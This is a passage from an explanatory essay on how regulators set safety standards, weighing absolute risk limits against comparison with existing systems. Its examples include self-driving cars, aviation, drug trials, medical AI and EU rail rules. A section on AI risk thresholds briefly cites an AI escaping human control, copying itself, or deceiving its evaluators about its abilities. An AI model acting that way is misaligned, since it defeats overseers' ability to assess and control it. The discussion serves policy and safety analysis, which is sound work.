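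The department records that people who wanted a higher standard called "equivalent" unambitious for machines with fast reactions and sensors on every side, and thought it might make the public less willing to accept self-driving vehicles. Research by DG Cities, a British consultancy, found that raising the standard above careful and competent driving could significantly increase public support. In a 2024 survey by Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, 68% of American adults wanted stricter safety standards for self-driving vehicles than for ordinary ones, and 3% wanted less strict ones. If Kalra is right about the danger of a backlash, a stricter standard might save lives by preventing one.

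Companies objected that a higher standard was unrealistic, and one respondent feared that very cautious self-driving cars would provoke people around them into driving more aggressively. In six public workshops that the department commissioned, support for the "careful and competent" standard was moderate, and support grew when participants understood that the standard meant better than average. Many still found the phrase ambiguous.

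The department proposes to apply the standard by assessing how vehicles behave. Its ten draft principles include obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and staying within the conditions the vehicle was designed for. It considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but rejected it for now. Trials in Britain are too small to produce statistically significant results, and collision figures are available only after the vehicles are in use.

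So the department assumes that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, self-driving vehicles together will be as safe as such drivers. The assumption is reasonable for people, because someone who signals, slows for rain and watches for children can usually also recognise a pedestrian in an unfamiliar costume. A machine might do everything on the examiner's list and still fail to recognise the pedestrian. The department itself expects self-driving vehicles to bring different risks from human drivers, so its approach relies heavily on the annual monitoring that the Act requires.

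The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to the law firm CMS. In June the minister responsible told Parliament that the government would submit the final statement for approval in 2027 (Lightwood, 2026, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*). CMS expects the whole authorisation scheme to be operating in the second half of 2027.

### The UN regulation on automated driving systems

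On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). There are two versions with a shared technical basis, because countries belong to different treaties. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the EU, Japan and South Korea are among those using a binding UN Regulation, and they recognise each other's approvals under it. The US, China and Canada work from a Global Technical Regulation, a template that binds a country only once that country writes it into its own law.

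The binding version was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) formally notified the countries in the treaty on 30 July, giving them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will count as adopted and take effect at the end of January 2027.

Both versions require an automated driving system to be free from unreasonable safety risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. To show this, a manufacturer needs a safety case for the system and a safety management system, meaning company procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the vehicle's life. It must also monitor its vehicles on the road and report on their performance.

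For a car that drives itself on motorways, the main claim might be that it handles motorway traffic at least as safely as a competent and careful driver. The manufacturer would support this with simulations, track tests and motorway drives, and would have to argue that the simulations are realistic and the tests cover the situations the car is likely to meet. The approval authority then reviews the case. There are few fixed pass-or-fail tests. Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

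How much the second requirement adds depends on what "unreasonable" means. Nolte and colleagues pointed out that earlier UN and EU rules defined unreasonable risk as risk above that of a competently and carefully driven vehicle. Under that definition, the two requirements are the same. If regulators keep them separate, a car could pass the human comparison and still fail the second requirement. For example, a car might have far fewer crashes than good drivers, but its software might misread one type of level crossing. A regulator could reasonably refuse to approve the car until the company had fixed the fault.

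Carmakers would prefer a test of unreasonable risk alone. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), their American trade association, objected that the draft did not define the human baseline or explain how a company should prove that its system matched it. It also objected to a rule in the January 2026 draft that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions". This rule, like the Law Commissions' no-fault standard, is stricter than the comparison with a careful driver, who will occasionally cause a collision. The association wanted American regulators to replace such absolute rules with a test of unreasonable risk, because some collisions are unavoidable even when the system works properly.

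Consumer Reports shares the worry about measurement but still accepts the human comparison as a foundation, and it wants objective criteria and independent checks of each safety case. In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and regulators mostly decide whether a risk is unreasonable when they investigate defects in vehicles already on the road. Without an outside check, the company that wrote the safety case would also decide whether it was good enough.

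The forum is addressing the measurement problem with a guidance document. In a draft amendment, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the competent and careful driver is a general concept, and manufacturers are asked to explain how they apply it. They may compare the system with a model of a reference driver or assess its behaviour, and neither method is preferred. The forum could adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The binding regulation will probably have been in force for more than a month by then, so the first manufacturers to apply may have to define the careful driver for themselves.

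## The case for absolute standards

A regulator can set a fixed limit on risk without defining what counts as a careful driver, but it must decide how much risk people should bear, regardless of how much they bear already. Supporters of absolute standards think every regulator has to make that decision eventually, and that comparison mostly postpones it.

Supporters of absolute standards mainly argue that people's safety depends on the total risk they face. Suppose a chemical plant exposes its neighbours to a 1 in 100,000 chance of death each year, and nine equally dangerous plants open nearby. All nine pass a comparison with the first plant, but the neighbours' annual risk is now about 1 in 10,000. A limit on each person's total risk would have stopped the building at some point, but a limit on each plant would not have, so it matters what the limit covers. American regulators of rocket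 launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million for each of explosive debris, toxic release and blast. According to Koessler and colleagues, they replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million.

A second argument is that a bad baseline lets a bad product pass. Suppose nurses who set drips by hand give the wrong dose to one patient in 200. A pump that makes the same mistake with one patient in 220 is an improvement, but it is still a bad pump if its maker could cheaply reduce that to one in 5,000. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) make the same argument about AI in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*: existing risk that nobody has dealt with is no reason to accept a similar risk from a new model. Defenders of comparison would reply that rejecting the pump leaves patients with the nurses' error rate. That is a good reply if the maker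 can't improve the pump, but not if it could do so within a few months.

Some hazards also have no baseline. Koessler and colleagues contrast cyberattacks, which criminals carried out long before AI could help them, with scenarios in which an AI system escapes human control. Before such systems existed, the second risk was zero, so the comparative test becomes:

R(new) ≤ 0 + margin

A margin of zero would ban any system that carried any risk of this kind. Any other margin turns the comparison into an absolute standard, and somebody has to choose the margin.

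### One in a billion flight hours

The best-known absolute limit is for large passenger aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) classifies failures of an aircraft's systems by how bad the result would be, and requires worse failures to be less likely. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's guidance for manufacturers, gives the figures.

| Class of failure | Typical result | Highest average probability per flight hour |
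|---|---|---|
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The limit of one in a billion per flight hour applies separately to each "failure condition", meaning an outcome such as losing all pitch control, whatever combination of faults causes it. If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they fly 90 million hours in total. At the limit, the chance that a given catastrophic failure ever happens to any of them is about 9%. This roughly matches the FAA's verbal definition, that the failure is not expected to occur in the entire life of all aircraft of the type.

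Manufacturers can't comply by calculation alone. No single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe, even if the part is calculated to be extremely reliable, with narrow exceptions such as failures that are physically implausible. If experience shows that a failure does happen, a calculated probability below one in a billion doesn't make the design acceptable.

A hidden failure could undermine the ban on single failures. If a backup pump has already broken unnoticed, one more fault could cause a disaster. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the binding rule behind the guidance, added a limit on such pairs of failures because the earlier criteria, which date from 1970, did not prevent the FAA from certifying an aircraft with this weakness. Under the guidance, the chance that the hidden failure is present should be no more than 1 in 1,000, and the chance of the second failure no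 more than about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. Together, these limits would allow one catastrophe per 100 million flight hours, so the one-in-a-billion limit still applies as well.

Comparison serves only as evidence in this regulatory system. If an aircraft system is simple and similar to one on other aircraft, the manufacturer can use the older system's service record to identify what might go wrong. For failures in the "major" class, the FAA may accept that record as proof of compliance. The older system's performance does not change the limit that the new one must meet.

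### British limits on individual risk

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sets limits on the risk to the person exposed to the danger. It treats a worker's risk of death as intolerable above about 1 in 1,000 a year. For members of the public, it uses the same two thresholds as the British nuclear regulator. If a risk falls between the two, the operator must make it "as low as reasonably practicable", a requirement that Koessler and colleagues trace to Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. Nuclear, aerospace and shipping regulators in other countries have since adopted this requirement.

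Suppose 1,000 people live near a plant that exposes each of them to a 1 in 50,000 risk of death each year. A new safety system would halve that risk for 20 years and so prevent, on average, 0.2 deaths. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £400,000. The operator can refuse on grounds of cost only if the cost is *grossly* disproportionate to the benefit, so it could refuse if the system cost £20 million but not if it cost £500,000.

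Requiring companies to reduce risk as far as is "reasonably practicable" addresses one complaint about fixed limits, that a company has no reason to improve once it has passed. But critics say that the phrase is vague, and that the requirement can make companies too cautious and discourage new technology.

### Fixed goals for an eye-disease AI

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system allowed to make a diagnosis without a doctor interpreting the result. It checks photographs taken at an ordinary clinic for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes.

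The trial's designers set its goals in advance. Sensitivity, the share of diseased patients whom the system detects, had to be above 85%. Specificity, the share of healthy patients whom it clears, had to be above 82.5%. Michael Abràmoff, the company's founder, and his colleagues reported the results in 2018. They enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites and could fully analyse 819. The system achieved a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, judged against specialist readers who had more detailed images.

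Comparison with doctors might have set a much lower standard. Some earlier studies had found that specialists who examined patients' eyes directly detected only about a third of the cases visible in detailed photographs. A system that detected 40% of those cases would have outperformed the doctors but still missed most of the patients who needed treatment.

A fixed goal leaves open how certain the regulator has to be that the system meets it. Only about 200 of the patients had the disease, so the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity was wide, from 81.8% to 91.2%. The measured sensitivity met the 85% goal, but the true sensitivity could have been lower than 85%. Raman and colleagues raise the same issue for AI risk thresholds, where developers have to decide whether just their best estimate or the whole interval must be on the safe side of the limit.

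The absolute test also applied only to the first product, IDx-DR, which came through the De Novo route. In 2020 a competitor, EyeArt, reached the market by showing substantial equivalence to IDx-DR.

### Unreasonable risk on American roads

American vehicle law has had an absolute standard since 1966, though not a numerical one. It defines motor vehicle safety as protection of the public against "unreasonable risk" of accidents. ISO 26262, the main international standard for faults in car electronics, similarly defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and calls a risk unreasonable if it is unacceptable in a given context by society's moral standards. Neither definition mentions a human driver, whereas the UN and EU rules described earlier define unreasonable risk by comparison with one.

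A company that wants to show its driverless car is free from unreasonable risk has to say what it considers reasonable and defend it. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, sets out what such a safety case should cover. It lists many things to consider, such as failing sensors, poor maintenance, unusual road users and passengers who do something foolish. It also requires an assessor independent of the people who built the system.

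One of its more useful requirements is for safety performance indicators, which measure whether the argument still holds. Suppose the safety case assumes that the car's software loses track of a cyclist no more than once in 100,000 encounters. If road data show it happens once in 20,000, that part of the argument is wrong, even if the car has never hit a cyclist. The company has to correct the car or the safety case without waiting for a crash.

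UL 4600 sets no maximum acceptable risk. This makes it usable for products as different as a lorry and a delivery robot, but two companies could follow it carefully and accept very different levels of risk.

The US has no federal standard for how safely an automated system must drive. Existing standards mostly concern equipment. So do the three rule changes that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration announced in September 2025, which would adapt requirements for gear selection, windscreens and lights to vehicles without manual controls. In January 2025 the agency had proposed a voluntary programme with independent assessment of companies' safety processes. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in early 2026, would require manufacturers to have a safety case. This would bring American law closer to UL 4600 but still would not define how much risk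 is unreasonable.

### Proposed limits for AI models

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds above which severe risks from their models would be intolerable. The same year, Koessler and colleagues proposed a way to set these thresholds. A company would decide the highest probability it would accept for a given amount of harm, work out which model abilities would push the risk above that level, and then test its models for those abilities.

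For example, a company might decide that its model may add at most a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a biological attack that kills over 1,000 people. It would then list the steps from a terrorist's first idea to the release of a pathogen, and estimate how much a model could help with each. If it found that a model able to guide a beginner through producing the pathogen would exceed the limit, that ability would become a "capability threshold". The company would have to add further safeguards before releasing a model that crossed it.

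Koessler and colleagues argue that starting from risk lets a company measure the risks of cyberattacks and biological attacks on the same scale, so it doesn't spend heavily on one danger while neglecting a greater one. They also say that setting the limit in advance makes it harder to decide, once a model is ready for sale, that its risk is acceptable after all.

But the company can still lower its estimate of the risk. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest giving each step of an attack to a different assessor so that nobody can steer the final figure. They are more worried about honest mistakes. There are few past incidents to learn from, and companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might misuse them. So they recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them, and that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds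 until risk estimates improve. They also think that regulators, rather than companies, should ultimately set the limits.

Raman and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, went further in February 2025 and proposed specific thresholds for eight kinds of risk. They hold that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk. They also want a margin of safety, particularly for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw them once they are released. If the danger begins when a model matches a human expert, they suggest setting the threshold about halfway to that level.

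Some of their thresholds are absolute, such as whether a model can copy itself, or can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators about what it can do. Others depend on a comparison. A model crosses the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it is "substantially more useful" than sources such as the internet and technical manuals, and the authors define "substantial" only as more than detectable. Their example of a numerical limit, for the spread of misinformation, uses the placeholders x% and y%. They warn strongly against comparing each new model with those already available, since the total risk could then grow exponentially, but they didn't find a way to avoid baselines altogether.

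Companies have mostly adopted the capability thresholds and left out the risk limits that were supposed to justify them. Ziosi and colleagues found in 2026 that these thresholds usually show that a model could cause harm, but not how likely the harm is. Some companies treat reaching a threshold as a reason to stop, and others as a signal to add particular safeguards. Anthropic has since moved away from an absolute commitment. The EU's Code of Practice requires companies to say what risk they will accept and to include a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail. Ziosi and colleagues report that companies often omit this margin. They also found that companies judge risks one at a time and seldom explain how they decide whether a model's total risk is acceptable, although total risk is the strongest reason for having an absolute standard.

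The Code allows a company to express its estimates in words such as "moderate" or "critical". That may be the honest choice when nobody can defend a number, but an outsider can't tell whether one company's "moderate" is another's "critical". Aviation doesn't have this problem because the FAA sets the limit for every manufacturer.

### Limits too low to test

The most serious objection to very strict limits is that nobody can test whether a system meets them. In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how long the tests would take. They took a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails, and the expected time until testers see one failure is:

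10 billion hours ÷ number of copies being tested

Running one copy of a system for 10 billion hours would take about 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running day and night, it would take 114 years, and a single failure in that time would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. Aviation's limit is ten times less strict, allowing a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per hour. But to show with 95% confidence that a system meets it, a manufacturer would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 34 years of continuous running with 10,000 copies.

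One way Butler and Finelli considered to shorten the tests was to measure how quickly software improves as programmers test and fix it, and then extrapolate. In one experimental program, removing bugs had cut the chance of failure on each input from 98% to 0.08%. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

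The other way is to have separate teams write two versions of the program, so that one can take over if the other fails. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours. But the teams may make mistakes in the same difficult places, and Butler and Finelli concluded that no experiment could establish independence at such low failure rates.

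The usual reply is that evidence about the design has to fill the gaps left by testing. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex, connected systems may be impossible, so it allows manufacturers to rely on "development assurance" instead. They write down everything the system must do, check that the list is complete and correct, and verify that the design satisfies it and limits the effects of any faults. The worse the consequences of a failure, the more rigorous this work has to be.

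Careful design surely makes software safer, but it is harder to say by how much. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, concluded that even a combination of testing, models of a system's structure and arguments from good engineering practice could not demonstrate the highest levels of reliability for complex software. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, later described the levels that anyone can claim with scientific justification as "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, a widely used industrial safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software while also stating that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

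Strigini (2025) observed in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses showing accidents to be sufficiently improbable are often wrong, though not through dishonesty. So one in a billion, which nobody has measured, is best understood as a target that forces manufacturers to add backups and look for hidden faults. Even this use of the number is harder to defend for AI models, because developers have a poor understanding of how the models work and why they fail, and so have less design evidence to offer.

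The objection is to very low failure rates, however, and many absolute standards don't require them. A trial of about 800 patients was enough to test IDx-DR. Butler and Finelli also noted that testers can verify a very low rate if a system makes few decisions and they can run through those decisions quickly. With one decision a month and a tenth of a second to test each, 16 days would be enough. (An aircraft's flight controls process ten or more inputs every second.)

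Comparison doesn't avoid the problem of testing for rare failures. If the baseline is an aircraft system that fails once in a billion hours, showing that a new system is equally good takes as much testing as showing that it meets an absolute standard of one failure in a billion hours. Comparing self-driving cars with human drivers on deaths alone would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving. Comparison is easier when the baseline is fairly dangerous, but passing such a baseline gives less assurance that the new system is safe.

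### Fixed numbers that began as comparisons

Another objection is that absolute limits are less independent of existing systems than they look. The FAA's guidance explains that one in a billion goes back to British rules for Concorde, the supersonic airliner, in the 1960s. At the time, the British authorities put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They estimated that the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of these, and assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions. The rest is arithmetic:

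1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The first number came from the safety of existing aircraft, and the second was a rough estimate. The third was a convenience, because adding up the probabilities of every possible catastrophe was too much work. If a modern aircraft has 500 such conditions, each right at the limit, its systems would cause a catastrophe once every 2 million hours, five times the rate the British intended to allow. The FAA says the figures are not its goals for accident rates, and that it has kept them because aircraft designed to these rules have proved acceptably safe in service.

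Other regulators also started from comparisons. According to Koessler and colleagues, some, including the HSE, looked at the risks people accept in everyday activities such as driving. American nuclear regulators looked at coal, the main competing source of electricity. Most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries, which may be why so many limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million per year.

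There is less agreement about large accidents. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the limits in one survey ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. The limits covered different activities, but differences in danger or benefit seem unlikely to account for a factor of 100,000.

This history undermines any claim that the numbers are objective, but the standards are still absolute, because the British authorities made their comparison once and then fixed the result. If airlines had become more dangerous in the 1970s, the limit for new aircraft would have stayed the same, whereas a comparison with the latest aircraft would have loosened it. But a fixed limit also doesn't tighten when technology improves. Flying is far safer than it was in the 1960s, so a rule that new aircraft must match today's could be stricter than one based on Concorde's time.

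In principle, a regulator could avoid comparison by weighing costs against benefits. Koessler and colleagues think this may be necessary for AI, which might bring benefits unlike those of any other industry. They found few regulators who had done it systematically. Shipping regulators had, but even they took their acceptable ratio of deaths to benefits from aviation, measuring benefit by airlines' revenue. That method would work badly for AI, since revenue may not reflect the value of a major scientific discovery, for example.

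## The case for comparison under strict conditions

The British authorities behind aviation's one-in-a-billion limit compared new aircraft with existing ones once and then kept the result. If a regulator instead compares every new product with the latest one, small increases in risk can build up. A middle position between a fixed limit and repeated comparison is that comparison is sound if the baseline is acceptably safe, relevant to the new product and fixed.

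### The arithmetic of drift

Suppose a regulator allows each new product to be slightly riskier than the one before. If the first product's risk is R₀, and each generation may be worse than the last by a fraction m, then after n generations the risk can reach:

R₀ × (1 + m)ⁿ

If m is 10% and the regulator compares each product with its predecessor, the tenth generation can be 2.6 times as risky as the original, even though every product passed its test. If the regulator compares every product with the original instead, the risk cannot exceed R₀ × (1 + m), or 1.1 times the original risk.

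How fast risk can grow also depends on how the regulator defines the margin. If the margin is always 10% of the *original* product's risk, the tenth generation can be at most twice as risky as the first. Risk can then grow only more slowly, but there is still no limit on how high it can go over further generations.

These are worst cases, though chained approvals have contributed to failures in medical devices and at Boeing. Risk rises this fast only if every company uses the whole margin, and most would rather sell an improvement.

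Keeping the original as the baseline has its own disadvantage. Suppose companies gradually halve the risk. A new product still only has to stay below 1.1 times the original level, so it could be 2.2 times as risky as the products then on sale. A regulator can avoid both problems by comparing each new product with the safest one approved so far:

R(new) ≤ R(safest so far) × (1 + m)

All of this assumes that the regulator can measure risk exactly. In practice, some products pass by luck. Suppose 20 companies each submit a product that is slightly too risky, and the test wrongly passes 5% of such products. On average, one gets through. If the original remains the baseline, the harm is limited to that product. But if any approved product can be a baseline, the next company can compare its product with the one that should have failed, so risk can drift upward even with a margin of zero.

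### Bio-creep in drug trials

Drug researchers call this kind of drift "bio-creep". When a treatment already prevents deaths or serious illness, doctors generally consider it unethical to give patients a placebo. Companies therefore compare a new drug with the existing one in a "non-inferiority" trial, which tests whether the new drug is worse by more than a set margin. The margin allows for a drug that works slightly less well but is easier to take or has fewer side effects.

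Regulators typically want a new drug to preserve at least half the effect of the older drug it is compared with, according to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, a study of registered and published trials. If each drug in a chain of such comparisons preserves exactly half the effect of the one before, the fourth drug has an eighth of the first one's effect.

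Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated such chains to see how often they end badly. Each chain began with a trial of an effective drug against a placebo. Patients on the placebo had the bad outcome, such as death, at 1.5 times the rate of patients on the drug. Ten non-inferiority trials of new drugs followed, and a drug passed if its trial showed, with the usual statistical confidence, that it kept at least half of its comparator's effect. In the main simulations, a drug that passed became the next comparator only if it also looked better than the current one. The researchers called a drug ineffective if the placebo rate was no more than 1.1 times the drug's rate.

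Drift was rare when each drug worked equally well in every trial. An ineffective drug passed in 0% to 6% of chains, depending on the other assumptions. The rate was highest when the typical new drug was much weaker than the first. Letting companies pick the comparator that gave a useless drug its best chance made little difference.

The results were worse when a drug's effect changed between trials. In one set of simulations, the share of patients who could respond to this class of drug fell from 95% in the first trial to 45% in the last, as might happen if patients who have found a good treatment stop volunteering. An ineffective drug then passed in up to 16.3% of chains, and a harmful one in up to 4.9%. When few patients can respond to either drug, the two look more alike, and the old drug's past results overstate its effect on the patients now in the trial. Even with larger trials, ineffective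 drugs passed in up to 10.2% of chains.

Some of the highest rates of ineffective drugs passing came when companies modelled each new drug on the current comparator. In one case, where new drugs were on average slightly weaker than the comparator and patients' response was also declining, an ineffective drug passed in 23% of chains. This rose to 44% when Everson-Stewart and Emerson ignored the uncertainty about how well the comparator worked. With either method, no ineffective drug passed when the average strength of new drugs stayed fixed. This is a concern for other industries, since many companies design a new product by adjusting last year's.

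Overestimating the first drug's effect also led to errors later. In one setting that the researchers examined closely, chains that eventually let through an ineffective drug had started with an average estimate of about 1.9 for the first drug's effect, compared with 1.7 in the other chains. The true figure was at most 1.5. Only 19 of the 1,000 chains in this setting failed this way, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but it makes sense that an exaggerated baseline would make later drugs look better than they are.

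### Software updates

Software chains can be much longer, because a company can update a program every month. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated a company that keeps updating a diagnostic AI. They allowed an update to lower either sensitivity or specificity by up to five percentage points if it improved the other.

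In one simulation, each proposed update lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the company alternated which measure lost. Two updates in a row left the program worse on both measures, though either one alone might look like a reasonable trade. In another simulation, the updates improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The table shows the final sensitivity and specificity, which were almost equal to each other in every case.

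| Baseline for each update | Updates gradually get worse (start: 0.79) | Updates improve, then fluctuate (start: 0.70) |
|---|---|---|
| Latest approved version | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Original version | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Every earlier approved version | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Comparing each update with the latest version allowed performance to decline steadily, while comparing it with the original allowed the company to lose improvements it had already made. Requiring each update to be acceptable against every earlier approved version prevented both problems, much like the "safest so far" rule, but caused delays. In another simulation, where every update was a large improvement, the program's average performance over the whole period was 0.75 under this rule and 0.77 when each update only had to match the latest version.

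This protection also depends on the patients staying much the same. If a hospital begins to see older patients, an update that was worse for last year's patients may be better for this year's. Feng and colleagues found that their method performed poorly when the ranking of versions kept changing. This limitation prompted a follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020). Feng and colleagues suggested that human experts could do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approval of updates in between.

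### Tests that miss a difference

*Through the looking glass* explains that a trial that can't tell good drugs from bad ones will probably fail to show an improvement, but may well find no difference between two drugs and so support a claim of non-inferiority. A company may therefore benefit from such a trial if it only wants to show that its drug is no worse, but it needs a trial that can tell good drugs from bad ones to show that its drug is better.

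One cause is patients who don't stick to their assigned treatment. If 10% of each group take the other group's drug, the measured difference shrinks by a fifth. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that this much switching can raise the chance of wrongly passing a drug from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%.

Researchers can limit drift by tying comparisons to the original evidence. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drugs, recommends setting margins at least partly from the comparator's own placebo trials, instead of relying on its result in a later comparison with another drug. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* proposes testing every length of treatment in a single trial to find out how short a course can be, so that one shortened course never becomes the baseline for the next.

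None of this helps if the original evidence is poor. Fleming (2008), in *Current issues in non-inferiority trials*, considers these trials reliable when the standard treatment has a large, precisely estimated effect and the estimate is relevant to the new trial.

### The European rail rule

European rail law applies similar conditions to equipment and working practices. A company that wants to install new signals, say, or run trains without guards has to follow the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013). The company decides whether the change is significant for safety. If it is, the company must identify the hazards and show that the risk from each is acceptable, and an independent assessor checks the work. The company can use any of three methods, and the assessor may not insist on a particular one:

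- **Codes of practice.** The company follows written rules that are relevant to the hazard and widely recognised in the rail industry.
- **A reference system.** The company compares the new system with a similar existing one.
- **Explicit risk estimation.** The company estimates the risk from the hazard, then judges it against criteria based on EU or national law.

The European Railway Agency's *Collection of examples of risk assessments and of some possible tools* (2022), a guide written for an earlier version of the regulation, includes one of these criteria. If a technical failure could lead directly to a catastrophe, the company need not reduce the risk further once the failure occurs no more than once per billion operating hours, the same figure as in aviation.

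A reference system has to meet four conditions:

- It has proved acceptably safe in use, and would still qualify for approval in the country where the company plans to make the change.
- It has similar functions and interfaces to the new system.
- It operates under similar conditions.
- Its physical environment is similar.

Requiring the earlier system to qualify for approval today is stricter than American medical device law, which lets a company compare a new device with one that nobody has sold for years.

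If a reference system meets the conditions, the law treats the risks it covers as acceptable, and the company can base its safety requirements on the older system's safety analysis or record. If the new system differs, the company must show that the new system is at least as safe. It can do this with another reference system, a code of practice or an explicit estimate. If it can't, it must add safety measures to deal with the differences.

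The regulation allows no margin, but it does not fix the baseline permanently. A system approved by comparison can become a reference system once it has proved safe in use, so chains can still form. Each reference system needs its own service record and has to satisfy current rules, which should stop a chain from drifting far.

The law also addresses companies that make a large change in small steps. When a company decides whether a change is significant, it has to take into account recent safety-related changes that it judged too small to matter. *Commission Regulation (EC) No 352/2009* (2009), which the current rule replaced, explained that this was to judge whether the changes together needed the full process. For example, eight changes that each raise risk by 5% raise it by 48% in total.

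### What a comparative safety case must show

If a comparison is to show that a system is safe enough, it has to combine the two formulas from the start of this discussion:

R(new) ≤ R(baseline) + margin ≤ T

The left half is the comparison. The right half says that even a system that uses the whole margin would stay within an acceptable level of risk, T. A safety case that rests on a comparison therefore has to support several smaller claims, most of which correspond to a condition in the rail rule:

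- The baseline is acceptably safe by today's standards, with room for the margin.
- The baseline does the same job as the new system and interacts with the same kinds of people and equipment.
- People use both systems under similar conditions and in similar surroundings.
- The company has found every difference that could affect safety, and has shown that none makes the new system too risky.
- The tests could have detected a difference large enough to matter.
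- The baseline is a specific version, and the changes since its last full assessment are small in total.

The last two conditions come more from drug trials and calculations of drift than from rail law. The EU's Code of Practice sets similar conditions for AI models.

Companies can easily overlook the claim that the baseline is safe, as they can with medical devices. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* warns that showing that two experimental therapies are equivalent usually teaches researchers little if neither has much evidence behind it, because both might be useless.

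Supporters of absolute standards can fairly ask why a regulator that has to choose T anyway shouldn't apply it directly to the new system. Comparison helps because, as with the knee implant, the baseline has a service record and the new system doesn't. Starting from that record saves a lot of work when the changes are small, but accounting for large changes may be as hard as assessing the new system from the beginning.

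### A German signalling example

An interlocking is equipment that stops a signaller from setting signals and points in a way that could make trains collide. The European Railway Agency describes how the German railway Deutsche Bahn used an existing electronic interlocking to set safety requirements for future ones. The work predates the EU rule, but it shows what evidence each claim needs.

Deutsche Bahn started with an interlocking already approved under a German code of practice, and the national safety authority followed and assessed the analysis. Under the current rule, a company would also have to show that the interlocking had performed safely in service and would still qualify for approval.

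To make the old and new systems comparable, the engineers described the interlocking by its functions and its connections to outside equipment, and left out its internal design. They looked for two hazards at each connection. The interlocking might send a wrong output, such as a command to show a green signal when the track ahead is occupied, or a correct input might be corrupted, so that the interlocking registers an empty track when a sensor has detected a train. A future interlocking with completely different electronics would have the same two hazards.

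The engineers then worked out how failures of the old system's components could combine to cause each hazard. They used the components' estimated failure rates to calculate how often each hazard would occur, and those rates became the maximum for future interlockings. For example, if the old system would wrongly show a green signal once in 500 million hours, a new one that did so once in 800 million hours would meet the limit for that hazard.

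Suppose a new interlocking receives its inputs through a shared data network instead of dedicated cables. Random faults in the network would count towards the existing limit for corrupted inputs. But an attacker could also forge a message, and Deutsche Bahn's analysis covered only hazards from technical faults. Comparison with the old system therefore couldn't show that this risk was acceptable, and the manufacturer would need a code of practice for secure communication or a separate risk estimate. It would also need to recheck the operating conditions if it sold the interlocking to a railway with much busier lines.

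Nobody can test an interlocking for 500 million hours, so this comparison is between two calculations. Some errors will partly cancel, for instance if both calculations use the same wrong failure rate for a component. But if the engineers overlooked a cause of failure in the new design, the resulting error will not cancel.

Deutsche Bahn's method deals well with drift because each generation has to meet rates calculated from the original interlocking, even if the previous generation was worse. But the analysis only set the requirements, so the maker of each new interlocking would still have to prove that its product met them.

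### New technology and useful changes

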